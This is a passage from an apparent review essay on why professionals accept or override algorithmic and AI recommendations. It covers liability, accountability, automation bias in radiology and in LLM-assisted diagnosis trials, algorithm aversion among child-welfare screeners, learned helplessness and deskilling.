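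On average, doctors also received higher ratings for the same treatment when the AI had recommended it. Americans rated a doctor who gave the nonstandard dose 5.16 if the AI had recommended it and 4.74 if the AI had advised against it. For the standard dose, the ratings were 5.45 and 5.03, so the AI's agreement raised the rating by 0.42 points in both cases. In German doctors' ratings, the AI's agreement added 0.76 points for the nonstandard dose and 0.24 points for the standard dose, though the latter was not significant.

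These differences are modest and come from a single story about one kind of cancer. Tacconelli and colleagues also excluded between a third and almost half of each group for not finishing the survey or failing attention checks, under rules they had registered in advance.

### The burden on doctors

In a 2025 opinion article in JAMA Health Forum, Patil, Myers and Lu-Myers argue that AI puts "an immense, almost superhuman, burden on physicians". As Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx* summarises their view, hospitals expect doctors to use AI to avoid errors but leave them responsible for deciding when to trust it. The researchers cite evidence that people consider doctors more liable than hospitals, AI vendors or regulators when treatment involving AI goes badly.

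In the model, doubling both F and O leaves the threshold unchanged but doubles the expected penalty for every choice. Doctors in that position may accept and reject the same recommendations as before while worrying twice as much about each one, which could be exhausting.

Patil and colleagues make an argument about the burden but do not measure it. Surveys confirm that doctors worry about lawsuits, with or without AI. *Radiologist burnout* cites a survey of breast-imaging specialists in which more than 52 percent of respondents named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress, making it the third most common source. In a European survey, 41 percent of respondents expected radiologists to take legal responsibility for an AI system's bad outcomes, and another 41 percent favoured sharing that responsibility with the manufacturer.

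Studies of mock jurors can show what doctors might have reason to fear, but not whether fear leads doctors to accept wrong advice. Doctors may misjudge what jurors think, trust their insurance to cover them, or put the patient first. Tacconelli and colleagues doubt that doctors choose treatments by calculating how a court would react. They think malpractice norms are more likely to influence doctors indirectly, through hospital policies, professional guidance and insurers.

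### What judges do when the cost of a mistake changes

Better evidence comes from cases where the penalties changed and researchers could see what professionals did. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) studied one such case in Kentucky. After an arrest there, a court officer phones a judge, who takes a few minutes to decide whether the defendant must post money to leave jail. A checklist tool rates the risk that the defendant will miss court or be rearrested as low, moderate or high.

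In June 2011, a new law began recommending release without money bail for all defendants whom a risk assessment tool rated low or moderate risk. Judges already had access to these ratings, and the tool's method of calculating risk did not change. If recommendations influenced judges only by informing them, this one should not have affected their decisions.

In Albright's alternative explanation, judges have a personal incentive to be harsh. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, the decision looks like a mistake, but nobody will ever know if a judge jails someone who would have behaved well. A recommendation to be lenient weakens that incentive, because a judge whose decision goes wrong can say that it followed the policy.

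Results from about 131,000 cases fit this explanation. Before the law, judges released 31 percent of low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. The law raised that share by an estimated 15 percentage points, based on a comparison with high-risk defendants, who had no recommendation.

The law also required judges to consider the risk ratings, which some had been ignoring, and this could explain some of the increase. Albright estimated that judges had already used the ratings in about 80 percent of cases and adjusted for the rest. After this adjustment, the recommendation itself raised lenient decisions by 4.6 to 6.2 percentage points, or 30 to 40 percent, for defendants just below the high-risk cut-off.

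She also looked at people arrested for misdemeanours who had none of the tool's risk factors. Judges can easily see without the tool that such people are low-risk, so its rating gave them almost no new information. The share of lenient decisions still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66 percent.

In the override model's terms, the recommendation lowered F, the penalty for following a lenient recommendation that turned out badly. But judges still imposed money bail in roughly half of the cases where the law recommended against it. The model can explain these overrides too, because O is tiny when nobody can tell that a jailed defendant would have behaved well, so even a small doubt makes overriding the safer choice.

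Albright did not observe what judges feared, so the role of liability is an inference. Some judges may have followed the recommendation because it came from the state legislature, whose wishes they thought they should respect. Overriding it also took some effort because judges had to give a reason, although a phrase such as "flight risk" was enough.

Elections provide a more direct test because they temporarily make a visible mistake more damaging. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, studied bail judges running in competitive partisan elections. Just before an election, these judges were much more likely to follow an algorithm's recommendation to detain high-risk defendants. Shortly after the election, their release decisions returned to normal.

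The model predicts this if an election raises O, the penalty for releasing someone the algorithm had correctly identified as dangerous. Another possible explanation is that the judges wanted to look tough on crime and the algorithm played little part. Either way, the extra detention did little for public safety, since the rate of misconduct before trial hardly changed.

Following an algorithm more often doesn't necessarily make decisions worse. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* that 90 percent of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Fear of blame can therefore accidentally improve some people's decisions by making them override the algorithm less often.

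### Tennis officials and public correction

Mistakes are easier to identify in tennis calls than in bail decisions, because a ball lands either in or out, whereas nobody knows what a jailed defendant would have done. Almog and colleagues used this clear standard to study tennis officials before and after 2006, when tournaments began to let players challenge calls with Hawk-Eye, a camera system that reconstructs where the ball landed. Officials make their calls without seeing Hawk-Eye's output, but the stadium screen shows everyone when they were wrong.

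When an official wrongly calls a ball in, correcting the call usually settles who won the point. A wrong out call stops play, so after correcting it the umpire must still decide whether to award the point or replay it, and players can argue about that decision too.

Almog and colleagues compared 109 matches in which players could not challenge calls with 589 in which they could. When players could challenge, officials called more of the close balls in, shifting towards the mistake that was less awkward to correct. The rate of mistaken "in" calls rose by 8.6 percentage points, from about 25 percent, for balls that landed up to 20 millimetres outside the line, while the rate of mistaken "out" calls fell by 4.1 points for balls just as close on the inside.

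They did so even though players were more likely to expose a wrong "in" call. Among wrong calls within 100 millimetres of the line, players got 33.8 percent of the "in" calls overturned and 21.6 percent of the "out" calls. Officials seem to have cared more about how unpleasant a correction would be than about how likely it was. After a public reversal, they leaned the other way on later close calls in the same match, and the shift was larger if they had wrongly called a ball out.

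The officials' overall error rate near the line was 1.1 percentage points lower when calls could be challenged, though the difference was not significant. The possibility of being corrected by a machine does not seem to have made them careless.

Tournaments did not adopt Hawk-Eye at random. When Almog and colleagues compared only tournaments with data from both periods, the shift was smaller and no longer statistically significant. Hawk-Eye also reviews a decision after the official has made it, whereas a doctor or judge usually sees the recommendation before deciding. The study is still useful because it compares what professionals did with a very accurate record of the correct calls.

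### Whether accountability improves judgement

Penalties can change which mistake a professional would rather risk. They may also make the professional examine the evidence more carefully and so estimate p more accurately. Psychologists have tested whether having to answer for a decision has this effect on people who use automation.

Much of the early work came from Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and their colleagues, who used simulated flights. In *Automation*, Skitka describes a typical task in which students keep a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map. An automated aid tells them when to act, but sometimes misses an event or gives a wrong instruction. In a 2000 study, *Accountability and automation bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick told some students they would have to answer for either their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Those students showed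 less automation bias, meaning they were less likely to accept the aid's wrong instructions or to miss events it had missed.

In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that making professional pilots accountable in a simulator had no significant effect on how well they performed. Performance depended instead on whether the pilots felt accountable. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* reports the same pattern in students and commercial pilots. Those who felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors.

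This is evidence that pilots who feel more responsible also check more carefully, but conscientiousness might explain both. The experimenters may have had little effect on professional pilots because pilots already expect to answer for their flying. If so, an employer who threatens experienced staff with more blame may gain little.

A smaller experiment suggests the opposite. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 undergraduates identified targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60 or 80 percent of the time. Those with the less reliable aid made more errors, but not if the researchers had made them accountable. Undergraduates in a laboratory start with little at stake, so accountability can change their behavior more.

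Research on decisions in general is just as mixed. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded in a 1999 review, cited by Hall (2015), that accountability can reduce or amplify biases. In their view, it helps most when people learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to a well-informed audience whose views they do not know. People who know what the audience thinks tend to express the same views.

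*Do the Right Thing* reports this kind of conformity among professionals. In the experiment, employees of several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability could lead them to emphasise what was acceptable to the people they answered to rather than the most accurate information. A caseworker whose manager has just bought an expensive risk tool may feel similar pressure to speak well of it.

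Research with current AI has not settled how accountability affects automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the strength of the bias appears to vary with accountability, the task and the interface. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. In all four, experts did tasks from their own field. Most of the nine used either online workers, who had no stake in the task and an incentive to finish quickly, or experts whose task did not match their work.

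The survey suggests that many participants had no incentive to check the AI properly. But experts also know more than online workers, which helps them notice mistakes whether or not they care about the consequences. To isolate the effect of accountability, researchers would have to give similar professionals the same AI and cases, and randomly choose which professionals must answer for the result.

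### Answering for the process or the outcome

The effect of accountability also depends on whether people answer for how things turned out (outcome accountability) or for how they reached the decision (process accountability). F and O are outcome penalties, since they fall on people whose decisions prove wrong. A process penalty falls on people who failed to check the output, even if it was right.

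Process accountability should therefore make defensive decisions less attractive, because a doctor who examined the evidence properly is safe whichever way they decided. The double-reading experiment offers some support. Jurors were more lenient when they could see a more careful process, although the radiologist missed the same bleed and the patient suffered the same damage. Even then, about half of them found fault.

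Process accountability does not improve every kind of judgement. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (2011) reports three studies in which people combined several clues into one judgement. When the task was simple and each clue could be weighed on its own, people who answered for their process made better judgements than those who answered for the outcome. They had no such advantage in complex tasks, where the meaning of one clue depends on the others. Much of medicine is complex in this way. Low blood pressure means something different in a healthy athlete than in a patient with a fever and a racing heart, and a doctor may judge such a case well without being able to explain each step.

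## Overconfidence in systems treated as objective

In the override model, p is the professional's own estimate of how likely the system is to be wrong. Someone whose estimate is too low will accept bad advice even if they have nothing to fear from rejecting it. If the penalties for wrongly accepting and wrongly rejecting advice are equal, a doctor who estimates a 10 percent chance of error will follow a recommendation that actually has a 60 percent chance of being wrong.

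Overconfidence in a system means expecting it to be right more often than it is on cases that the person deciding cannot tell apart from the one at hand. A doctor who expects a tool to be right on 90 percent of such cases is overconfident by 20 percentage points if it is right on only 70 percent. How often the doctor follows the tool does not measure overconfidence, because following a very accurate tool nearly every time can be the best choice.

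### Too much trust and too little

An experiment in dermatology shows the difference. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, gave 46 physicians 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians first answered alone. They then saw an answer from CORA, a language-model assistant that cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports, and judged whether the citations supported it. After that they could change their own answer. The published counts for the 736 decisions work out as follows:

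| | CORA was right | CORA was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Physician was right alone | 473 | 48 |
| Physician was wrong alone | 171 | 44 |

The physicians got 521 answers right alone (70.8 percent) and 608 with CORA's help (82.6 percent). CORA itself was right 644 times (87.5 percent), so they would have gained another 36 correct answers by accepting all of its answers. They lost more correct answers by trusting CORA too little than by trusting it too much. They failed to switch to CORA's answer in 61 of the 171 cases where only CORA was right, and gave up their own answer in 17 of the 48 cases where only they were right.

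A physician who can tell which of CORA's answers are weaker can still do better than accepting all of them. CORA was right 92.9 percent of the time when most raters thought at least one citation supported its answer, and 65.8 percent of the time when most thought none did. A physician who expects 87.5 percent on every question is overconfident by about 22 points on the unsupported answers and slightly underconfident on the others. If this physician would get 75 percent of the unsupported questions right without CORA, they would do better to keep their own answers on those questions and take CORA's on the rest.

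The physicians used the citations in roughly this way, but the citations sometimes misled them. When CORA was wrong, physicians kept their own correct answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they saw no support for CORA's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought a citation supported it. These numbers are small, and a physician who was already half persuaded may have been more inclined to see support in the citation.

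### Why numbers carry authority

Many systems give a score with no citation to check, and people may still regard the score as more objective than a colleague's opinion. The historian Theodore Porter argues in *Trust in Numbers*, and again in *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity* (Porter, 1996), that the authority of numbers comes from the weak position of the people who use them. In his account, officials and experts turn to impersonal rules when outsiders distrust their judgement, and he calls the result mechanical objectivity. A decision that follows from a rule is harder to attack as biased than one that depends on somebody's discretion.

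His main example is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which built dams and flood defences. A 1936 law allowed it to build a flood-control project only if it found that the benefits exceeded the costs. Electricity companies and railways, which objected to competition from public dams and waterways, sent people to congressional hearings to attack the Corps's figures. The Corps also fought a rival agency, the Bureau of Reclamation, over a dam on the Kings River in California. The two agencies measured benefits differently and got contradictory results. After more than a decade of open conflict, uniform methods seemed the only way to avoid another fight, though they reduced the agencies' freedom to plan.

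American accountants lost a similar argument. In the 1920s and 1930s, some of their leaders said that figures alone often mislead and that the public should rely on professional judgement. Regulators wanted standard categories because they feared that investors would otherwise lose confidence in company accounts. Porter concludes that a profession that can only calculate by the rules is fairly weak, since elites are the people allowed to use discretion. If he is right, a benefits officer has more reason than a senior surgeon to rely on a score.

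A score calculated by rules still depends on human judgements. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child-welfare hotline staff use a risk score from 1 to 20 to help decide which calls to investigate. According to *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020), one model predicts whether the authorities will remove a child from home, and another predicts whether someone will call about the child again. The tool displays the highest score that either model gives any child in the case. Somebody had to choose those two outcomes and decide to show the highest score rather than an average, but the person taking the call sees only the result.

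Porter's argument explains why officials want numbers they can show to critics, but it does not establish that officials believe those numbers. An official can cite a score purely for protection, which is legitimising use, without being overconfident in it. To find out whether people trust a system too much, researchers have to observe what those people do when it is wrong.

### How automation bias works

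Automation bias, which is trusting a system instead of checking it, often begins when people see the system's output before forming their own view. In Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, radiologists looking for aneurysms (bulges in the brain's arteries) had to examine the software's marks before the original scan, so they were judging a proposed answer rather than producing one. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) describes this as a change from decision-maker to reviewer, and warns that a plausible suggestion can stop clinicians from considering less common diagnoses.

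Whether physicians answer before or after seeing the AI's opinion may matter less than it seems. Chanda's physicians committed to an answer before they saw CORA's, and some still gave up correct answers. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved diagnostic performance whether it gave the first opinion or the second.

Professionals must then decide whether to check the system's answer, and checking takes time and effort. The radiologists in the aneurysm study spent an average of 136 seconds on a scan with the software and 179 seconds without it. Saving time is one reason to buy such software, but some of the saving may come from looking less carefully. Disagreeing also takes effort. Maximin Lange, who tests language models on medical cases, says in Managed Healthcare Executive's *Overcoming the overconfidence problem* (2026) that when a fluent system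 makes a reasonable-sounding recommendation, "the cognitive cost of disagreeing with it is considerable".

People who do look at the evidence may still pay less attention to whatever contradicts the output. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises an influential 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which attributed automation bias to how people divide their attention. The review found that people are especially likely to skip independent checks when they have a lot to think about. On this account, a doctor can miss contrary evidence that is on the screen.

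The bias produces two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on a wrong output, such as ordering a test for an aneurysm that isn't there. An omission error is failing to act because the system gave no warning. The radiologists in Kim and colleagues' study made commission errors, and their comments suggest a risk of omission errors too. Many assumed that the manufacturer had tuned the software to catch nearly everything, and worried little about aneurysms it might miss. In most recent medical experiments, participants received wrong advice rather than no warning, so there is better evidence on commission errors than on omission errors.

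### Radiologists and experience

In a well-known medical experiment from 2023, *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists saw a suggested rating for each one, which they believed came from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

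| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience reduced the effect, but even the most experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the ratings right when the suggestion was wrong. The gap between accuracy with correct and incorrect suggestions somewhat exaggerates the harm, because correct suggestions can also raise accuracy. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, adds that the AI was simulated, so the results measure how radiologists respond to supposed AI advice and can't be applied directly to practice.

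Kim and colleagues had nine radiologists each read the same 20 scans with and without real commercial software, at least four weeks apart. The software put at least one false mark on half of the scans. The three inexperienced radiologists were certain that there was no aneurysm at the falsely marked spots in 19 of 30 readings without the software, but in only 7 of 30 with it. The three moderately experienced radiologists went from 18 to 14, which was not a significant change, and the three very experienced ones stayed at 19.

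The inexperienced radiologists also gained the most. Without the software they found 69 percent of the real aneurysms, and with it they found all of them. Their extra trust led them to recommend more follow-up scans for healthy patients, but it stopped them from missing patients who needed treatment. Whether that is better overall depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

When a condition is rare, software that checks scans for it can produce more false marks than correct ones. About 2 percent of people have a cerebral aneurysm. Suppose that software finds 95 percent of aneurysms and wrongly marks 5 percent of healthy people's scans. Among 1,000 people, it will correctly mark 19 and wrongly mark 49, so only 28 percent of its marks are right. A radiologist who knows that the software is "95 percent accurate" and assumes that each mark has a 95 percent chance of being right is overconfident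 by 67 percentage points.

Other studies also find that less experienced people are more easily misled. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, wrong AI feedback lowered accuracy in reading X-rays by 4.8 percentage points overall and by 9.6 points among students. Correct feedback raised accuracy by about 13 points in both groups. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports a much larger difference between two levels of radiology training, with an odds ratio of 0.09 in favour of the more advanced group. However, the study included only 20 residents, who read written descriptions instead of images.

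Experience may help because people who can judge the scan themselves can compare the output with their own reading. But experience would be a poor safeguard if professionals lost that skill through years of using the software.

### Doctors given wrong advice by ChatGPT

Since 2025, researchers have run randomised trials in which doctors receive deliberately wrong advice from a language model. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional patients and could consult ChatGPT's (GPT-4o) recommendations as well as ordinary medical resources.

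Half of the physicians could see ChatGPT's six original recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into three of them. Examiners who did not know which group a physician was in scored the diagnoses and the reasoning behind them. The average score was 84.9 percent with the original recommendations and 73.3 percent with the altered ones. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points. The share of correct top diagnoses was 90.5 percent in the first group and 76.1 percent in the second.

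Using the advice was optional, and according to NEJM Clinician, about 70 percent of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT. The 20-hour course did not fully protect the physicians from being misled, but every participant had taken it, so the trial cannot show whether it helped. GPT-4o's age matters little for this result because the researchers wrote the errors themselves. A better model would make such errors less often, but doctors would not necessarily get better at catching them.

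The trial also had no group working without ChatGPT, so it does not show that flawed advice is worse than none. In a separate Pakistani trial with 58 physicians, described by Managed Healthcare Executive, those who could use a language model scored 71.4 percent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 42.6 percent for those who could not. The two trials' scores are not directly comparable, but the large gap in the Pakistani trial suggests that doctors' diagnostic reasoning could be much worse if they refused to use the model.

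A follow-up, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested 72 AI-trained physicians with ChatGPT-5.1, whose recommendations again contained serious errors in three of six cases. Half of the physicians also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark, along with a traffic-light rating of each recommendation derived from three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Some of the other group's errors were therefore avoidable with guidance on which recommendations to doubt.

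Explanations have been less helpful. *AI Consilium* cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. It also cites Umerenkov and colleagues, who found that explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis even though the explanations contained errors.

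A tool can also make people more confident without making them right. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians diagnosed 62.5 percent of cases correctly when the software suggested the right diagnosis and 40 percent when it suggested the wrong one. They felt somewhat more confident with the software than without it, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Their confidence did not vary with whether the software was right.

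These trials deliberately included many AI errors, and a system that seldom errs may do much less harm in total. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which the AI's prediction was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 readings. Pathologists adopted a wrong prediction to the patient's detriment in 12 readings, which is 0.2 percent of all readings but 10 percent of those where the AI was wrong. The first percentage matters more to a hospital deciding whether to use the software, though the second is a better measure of how well its pathologists catch mistakes. AHRQ warns that people monitor highly reliable systems less carefully, so the second percentage could rise over time.

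Doctors can give the same wrong answer as the software without having trusted it. In the dermatology experiment, the physicians had already been wrong in 44 of the 92 cases where CORA was wrong. Some cases can be hard for both people and software, so counting only wrong final answers will attribute to the software some mistakes that doctors would have made anyway.

### Algorithm aversion and the Allegheny screeners

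People can also trust a system too little. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to ignore a system's recommendations after seeing that it can be wrong, even when it is more accurate than human judgement. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that most research on it concerns forecasts, such as sales or whether a defendant will appear in court, where nobody can be right every time. Research on automation bias has mostly concerned aircraft cockpits, medical diagnosis and industrial faults, where a person could in principle find the right answer. A bail judge may therefore tend to trust a system too little, and a radiologist too much.

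A technical fault in the risk tool used by Allegheny County's hotline provided a rare test with real decisions. After the county introduced the tool in August 2016, the fault sometimes replaced real data with zeros, so the screeners who took the calls saw wrong scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues later calculated the correct scores and found that most of the displayed scores were right or close, but some were far off.

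The screeners took some account of the tool. Before its introduction, they investigated 58 percent of the cases it would have rated most dangerous. Afterwards, they investigated 71 percent. The tool labelled such cases "mandatory", and screeners needed a supervisor's approval to close one without an investigation. Even so, they investigated only 66 percent of the cases with that label, and 57 percent of those labelled by mistake.

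They were better at catching scores that were too low. Among cases with displayed scores between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those that should have scored higher and about 30 percent of the others. After investigating, social workers opened a case for more than half of the underestimated families and for 15 percent of the others in that range, which suggests that the choice of which cases to investigate was good.

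Scores that were too high had no such clear effect, except at the top of the scale. This may be because screeners fear leaving a child in danger more than they fear an unnecessary visit, which would fit the evidence on radiologists and blame.

The screeners may never have realised that a score was wrong, but they were still doing the kind of independent checking that automation bias is supposed to displace. They heard the call and could look up the family's records, and either source could reveal a danger that the score missed. De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that screeners could see the original records, had time to inspect them and had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. Because the researchers studied past decisions, they could not test which of these factors mattered, or whether staff hired later would do as well.

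Some clinical evidence is also reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a real-world trial in which researchers compared the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help with those of doctors without it. A classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, so there was no sign that doctors were copying the chatbot's assessments. The comparison does not show what doctors would have done if an assessment had been wrong.

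### Whether responsibility without control adds to the bias

Automation bias appears even in people who bear no real responsibility for the outcome and are free to reject the advice. The physicians in the ChatGPT trials were diagnosing fictional patients, so no one could sue or discipline them over the result, and they had full authority to ignore ChatGPT's advice. The students in Skitka's simulated flights had even less at stake.

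Dratsch told RSNA News that users who feel accountable for their decisions may show less automation bias, and experiments on accountability partly support him. But responsibility can also make people follow advice they don't believe. Two radiologists in the aneurysm study said they would feel compelled to follow up on the software's marks for legal reasons, even when they doubted there was an aneurysm. An outside observer would count this as automation bias, but these radiologists have judged the software's accuracy correctly and are protecting themselves, so they are not overconfident in it.

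Professionals may accept advice they trust less, even without a legal threat. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a small experiment mostly with nurses, participants trusted wrong recommendations less than correct ones on average but still accepted half of the wrong ones. They may have found them plausible, wanted to save effort, or had no easy way to check. By contrast, 223 dermatologists in a 2025 study by Küper and colleagues, which the paper cites, mostly relied on their own judgement rather than AI. As specialists doing a familiar task, they probably needed the advice less.

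A lack of control might even reduce trust. De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute algorithm aversion partly to people's lack of agency and to opaque systems, and cite experiments in which people knowingly gave up some accuracy to gain some control over an algorithm's output. On that evidence, a caseworker who can neither inspect nor adjust a risk tool may be more likely to disregard it than to trust it.

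Being unable to inspect how a system works probably matters most when people have no other evidence. The Allegheny screeners could not see how the tool had calculated a score, but they could consult the records and form their own view. An officer who sees only a fraud flag cannot do that, however sceptical they are. No trial described here varied access to other evidence while keeping the advice, workload and penalties the same, so the effect of that access on overconfidence remains a reasonable guess.

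Workload may matter more than any of this. AHRQ notes that automation bias is particularly likely under time pressure or a heavy workload, and that clinicians may have to review AI outputs less carefully to save as much time as promised. An employer who introduces software and then raises daily caseloads can lead staff to rely on it too much, even when they have the right to inspect and refuse its output.

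## How professionals learn to stop intervening

A benefits officer may let a wrong debt notice go out because they trust the system that produced it. They may also do so out of learned passivity, when they suspect the notice is wrong but stay silent because their earlier objections had no effect.

Officers can also become passive because their job leaves them little to decide, or because their skill and attention fade while software does the work. These cases look alike from the outside but need different remedies. An officer who thinks objecting is useless needs to see an objection succeed, while one who can no longer recognise a wrong debt needs practice.

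### Experiments on learned helplessness

Psychologists first studied learned helplessness in dogs. In *Learned Helplessness*, Maier and Seligman (1976) describe their best-known experiment, from 1967, which used three groups of eight dogs. One group received electric shocks that the dogs could end by pressing a panel with their noses. The researchers paired each of these dogs with one in a second group, which received the same shocks but could not end them. The third group received no shocks.

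A day later, the researchers put all the dogs in a box where they could escape a shock by jumping over a barrier. The dogs that had controlled the earlier shocks learned to escape as readily as those that had received none. Six of the eight dogs that had no control over the earlier shocks never escaped. Because the dogs with and without control had received identical shocks, the difference must have come from control.

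The passive dogs were physically able to jump, and often bounded across the box when someone opened the far door at the end of a session. But roughly a third of the 150 or so dogs that received inescapable shocks between 1965 and 1969 later escaped normally.

Maier and Seligman define control over an outcome as the ability to change its probability by acting. If a debt team withdraws one wrong debt in ten whether or not an officer objects, the officer has no control. If the team withdraws one in ten after an objection and none otherwise, the officer has a little control but may never discover it. An officer who objects five times has a 59 percent chance of seeing all five objections fail.

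Hiroto and Seligman (1975) found similar effects in people who had first faced noise they could not stop or problems they could not solve. Maier and Seligman describe how such a student might tackle anagrams that all follow the same pattern. He gives up on most of the early ones after about a minute, but slowly solving several in a row ends his passivity, and he finally sees the pattern.

### The 2016 revision

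The original theory of learned helplessness was that animals became passive because they had learned that their actions made no difference. It could not easily explain why the passivity usually disappeared within two or three days. In *Learned Helplessness at Fifty* (2016), Maier and Seligman reversed their explanation. They now think that passivity is the default response to prolonged aversive events, and that what animals learn is that they have control.

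*From helplessness to controllability* (Baratta, Seligman and Maier, 2023) sets out the evidence, mostly from male rats that could end shocks by turning a wheel. Prolonged shock strongly activates serotonin cells in the brainstem, which leads to passivity and fear. When a rat has control, part of its prefrontal cortex detects this and reduces the activity of those cells.

Researchers tested this explanation by switching off the prefrontal area while rats could stop shocks by turning a wheel. The rats still learned to turn the wheel, but later behaved as if they had never had control. When researchers instead activated the area in rats that could not stop the shocks, those rats later escaped normally. Rats that had controlled shocks in adolescence also coped better with inescapable shocks 56 days later.

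The revision matters for staff who have never had a successful override. Under the original theory, a new officer expects objections to have some effect and loses that expectation as those objections fail. Under the revised theory, an officer in a stressful job could become passive without ever having an objection rejected, because nothing has taught them that objecting works. This could happen to anyone who joined after the software arrived. Colleagues who had decisions reversed before then might keep trying for longer. If so, a memo inviting staff to override the system would help new recruits less than seeing an override succeed.

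These findings may not apply to an office. Control did not protect female rats, even though they learned to turn the wheel as well as males did. The females relied on brain circuits for habits, whereas the males used circuits that track the consequences of an action. When researchers blocked a dopamine receptor in the females' prefrontal cortex, control protected them too. Baratta and colleagues do not know whether people show a similar sex difference, and they call their own application of the research to human therapy speculative. Even in male rats, control left some reactions unchanged, including stress hormone release.

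### Jobs that leave little to decide

Robert Karasek proposed a different source of passivity in *Job Demands, Job Decision Latitude, and Mental Strain* (1979). His model classifies jobs by their demands, such as the amount and pace of work, and by their decision latitude, meaning how much say people have over their work and how far they can use their skills. The examples below apply his four job types to work with automated systems.

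| | Little decision latitude | Much decision latitude |
|---|---|---|
| **High demands** | High-strain job: a caseworker with a long queue who must follow the scores | Active job: a hospital specialist with many difficult cases and the freedom to reject the software's advice |
| **Low demands** | Passive job: an operator watching a system that almost never needs help | Low-strain job: an expert with few cases who decides how to handle each one |

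Karasek predicted the most strain in jobs with high demands and little control. He expected people to learn and take initiative when demands and control were both high, and to become passive when both were low. In his model, low control therefore makes strain more likely when demands are high and passivity more likely when they are low.

The prediction about strain has fairly good support. Van der Doef and Maes reviewed 63 studies in 1999 and found that people in high-strain jobs tended to have lower well-being and more burnout. They found less consistent evidence that control reduces the effect of high demands, rather than being good for people in any job. Many such studies rely on workers' own descriptions of their jobs, and someone who is already exhausted may describe the same job as less controllable.

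Fewer researchers have tested the prediction about passivity. Karasek found in Swedish survey data that people in passive jobs were less active in their leisure time and in politics, though less active people may choose such jobs. In 2005, Taris and Kompier reviewed 18 studies of learning at work. Most supported the idea that high demands and high control encourage learning, but the reviewers found weaknesses in the methods and the theory.

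Unlike learned helplessness, this kind of passivity does not require a distressing experience or a failed attempt to intervene. An operator may have full authority to stop a machine and still lose initiative because they rarely have a reason to use that authority. Software can also move a job from one type to another. When it takes over a caseworker's decisions, the model predicts mainly strain if managers then double the caseload, and passivity if the caseload stays the same and only routine approvals remain.

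### The ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper on industrial process control, Lisanne Bainbridge described a third way people become passive. Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, but leave people to handle whatever the designers could not automate. The operator must take over when something goes wrong, which takes more skill than routine work, but automation removes the routine work that kept the operator in practice. The operator must also watch for rare faults, although people cannot pay close attention for long to a display on which almost nothing happens.

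In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) report a rare measurement of what happens to professionals when the software is off. They studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years of experience. In late 2021, the centres introduced software that marks possible polyps on the screen, and from then on it switched on or off automatically depending on the date.

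In the three months before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months after, the rate fell to 22.4 percent of the 648 colonoscopies done without AI, a drop of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained significant after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

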